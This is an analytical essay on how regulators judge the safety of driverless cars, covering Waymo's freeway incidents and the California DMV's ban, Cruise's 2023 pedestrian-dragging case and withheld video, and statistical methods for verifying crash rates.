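A stronger objection concerns the choice of comparison group. The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people driving old cars without automatic braking, whereas Waymo's fleet is new and well maintained. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional in a new car would want a comparison with such drivers, and Waymo's advantage would probably be smaller. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the service at all can reasonably compare it with the ordinary traffic it joins.

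Waymo's own staff also did the analysis. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, object that there is still no systematic third-party testing programme and that companies disclose only limited information about how they test. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal reports, but the mileage and the company's pre-release tests are harder to check.

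### How Waymo lost the freeways

For years, Waymo's public service stayed off freeways. In the 2019 data, its Phoenix cars kept to roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour and did not drive without an operator in heavy rain or dust storms. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company expanded in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads. Waymo let employees take driverless freeway rides before it opened them to the public.

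The table follows the freeway service from its opening, based mainly on Potter and on Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Waymo opened freeway rides to the public |
| April and May 2026 | Cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into closed lanes, and Waymo paused the rides |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalled the software and reported more than a dozen such incidents to federal regulators |
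| July 2026 | Waymo resumed the rides with updated software |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November 2026 | A car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November 2026 | The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported another recall on 21 November. Service on ordinary streets continued, at more than half a million rides a week.

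According to Waymo, the incidents at the Route 101 closures involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed the 82% figure, however many times they happened. The DMV acted instead on the risk of severe injury, which crash records can't show until somebody is hurt. Its spokesperson, quoted in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026), called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The draft rules define such a hazard as a condition likely enough to cause severe injury that the DMV shouldn't wait for an investigation to finish.

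The DMV withdrew Waymo's approval for driverless freeway driving and left the rest in place. Freeway driving is partly a new operating domain and partly a new capability, since a car at 65 miles per hour has to recognise a closure much further ahead and can't just stop in its lane while it computes a response. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service. The company therefore returned to the first stage on freeways, where a person has to sit at the wheel.

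After similar incidents on 18 May, the DMV had imposed milder restrictions on Waymo and the company had made corrections, but the cars entered closures again. The bar will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not published a number of closures that the cars would have to handle correctly.

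Shadow mode could supply much of that proof. A specialist could drive past closures while the software recorded which lane it would have taken. Adjudicators could score each decision without reconstructing anything, as with a diagnosis, because the software's decision doesn't affect whether the lane is closed. About 300 closures without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the software enters fewer than one in 100, by the formula for trials without a failure. The closures would all have to be different, because cars with the same design can make the same mistake at the same place, as three did on 5 November.

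A record of this kind wouldn't settle the highway patrol incident, because officers who weave across the lanes to slow traffic react to the cars behind them. The log would show only how they reacted to the specialist's driving.

### The video that the DMV did not see

In 2023, the DMV took far more away from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. That August, the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and it agreed.

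On 2 October, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Liu and colleagues. Engineers later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over.

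Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them video from the car. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Officials learned of it from another government agency and obtained the full recording about ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had intended to let officials watch the video without explaining it, that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that the employees had failed to point out the most important part.

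On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

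The dragging was a fault in one rare situation, and a company could have repaired it in a few weeks. The withheld information did more damage, because the same people had supplied every other record that Cruise submitted. A regulator who grants a wider approval on the basis of shadow decisions would be even more vulnerable to withheld information. A crash leaves an injured person, witnesses and a police report, but a bad shadow decision is recorded only in the company's log. If the company deletes that entry or never shows it to anyone, no outsider has any reason to look for it.

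California's new rules reduce this dependence somewhat. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. Officers witness only some violations, but they don't work for the manufacturer. The DMV can also demand information about particular incidents. But after companies complained about the burden, it dropped plans to make them explain the causes of each hard-braking event and submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any important change.

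Liu and colleagues propose that independent testers examine the cars without looking inside the software. In the first part of the test, a car faces set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, at several levels of danger. The second part puts the driving software into simulated traffic in which other drivers behave dangerously more often than in real life. The testers correct for this with importance sampling, so if a certain kind of cut-in is 100 times as common as on real roads, each crash that follows counts as a hundredth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is then unbiased, provided the simulated drivers behave like real ones, and estimating it takes far fewer miles. The method would give a regulator a crash rate that didn't come from the company, although the company would have to provide its software.

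### Easy roads, new software and rare deaths

Companies choose where their cars drive and can keep them off the road in storms. This probably has a modest effect on comparisons with human drivers. If 5% of human miles were in weather that tripled the crash rate, a fleet that avoided such weather would look about 9% safer than equally good human drivers, which is far less than 82%. The effect on the next approval is more serious, because the conditions missing from the record, such as storms and freeways, are the ones a company will want to add.

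The software also changes between stages, and often within them. Waymo's 270 million miles were spread over several years and many versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest one argument for pooling the miles anyway. If a simple safety system that doesn't change catches most of the learned software's errors, the car as a whole might stay about equally safe from version to version. They call this only a first approximation, because each update changes the errors that the safety system has to catch. The freeway incidents are consistent with that caution, since three cars drove into a construction zone four months after an update meant to fix how the software handled such zones.

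Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, and even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the study's 275-million-mile requirement. A single death would make the evidence much weaker, because cars exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 21% chance of being in no more than one fatal crash over that distance.

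With numbers this small, the result can depend on which crashes are counted. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the national figures for human drivers also include crashes in which a blameless driver was waiting at a red light. A company could avoid combining data from different software versions by freezing its software and restarting the count. A fleet driving 20 million miles a month would then need almost 14 months without a death to reach 275 million miles, and the company could not fix any faults it found during that time.
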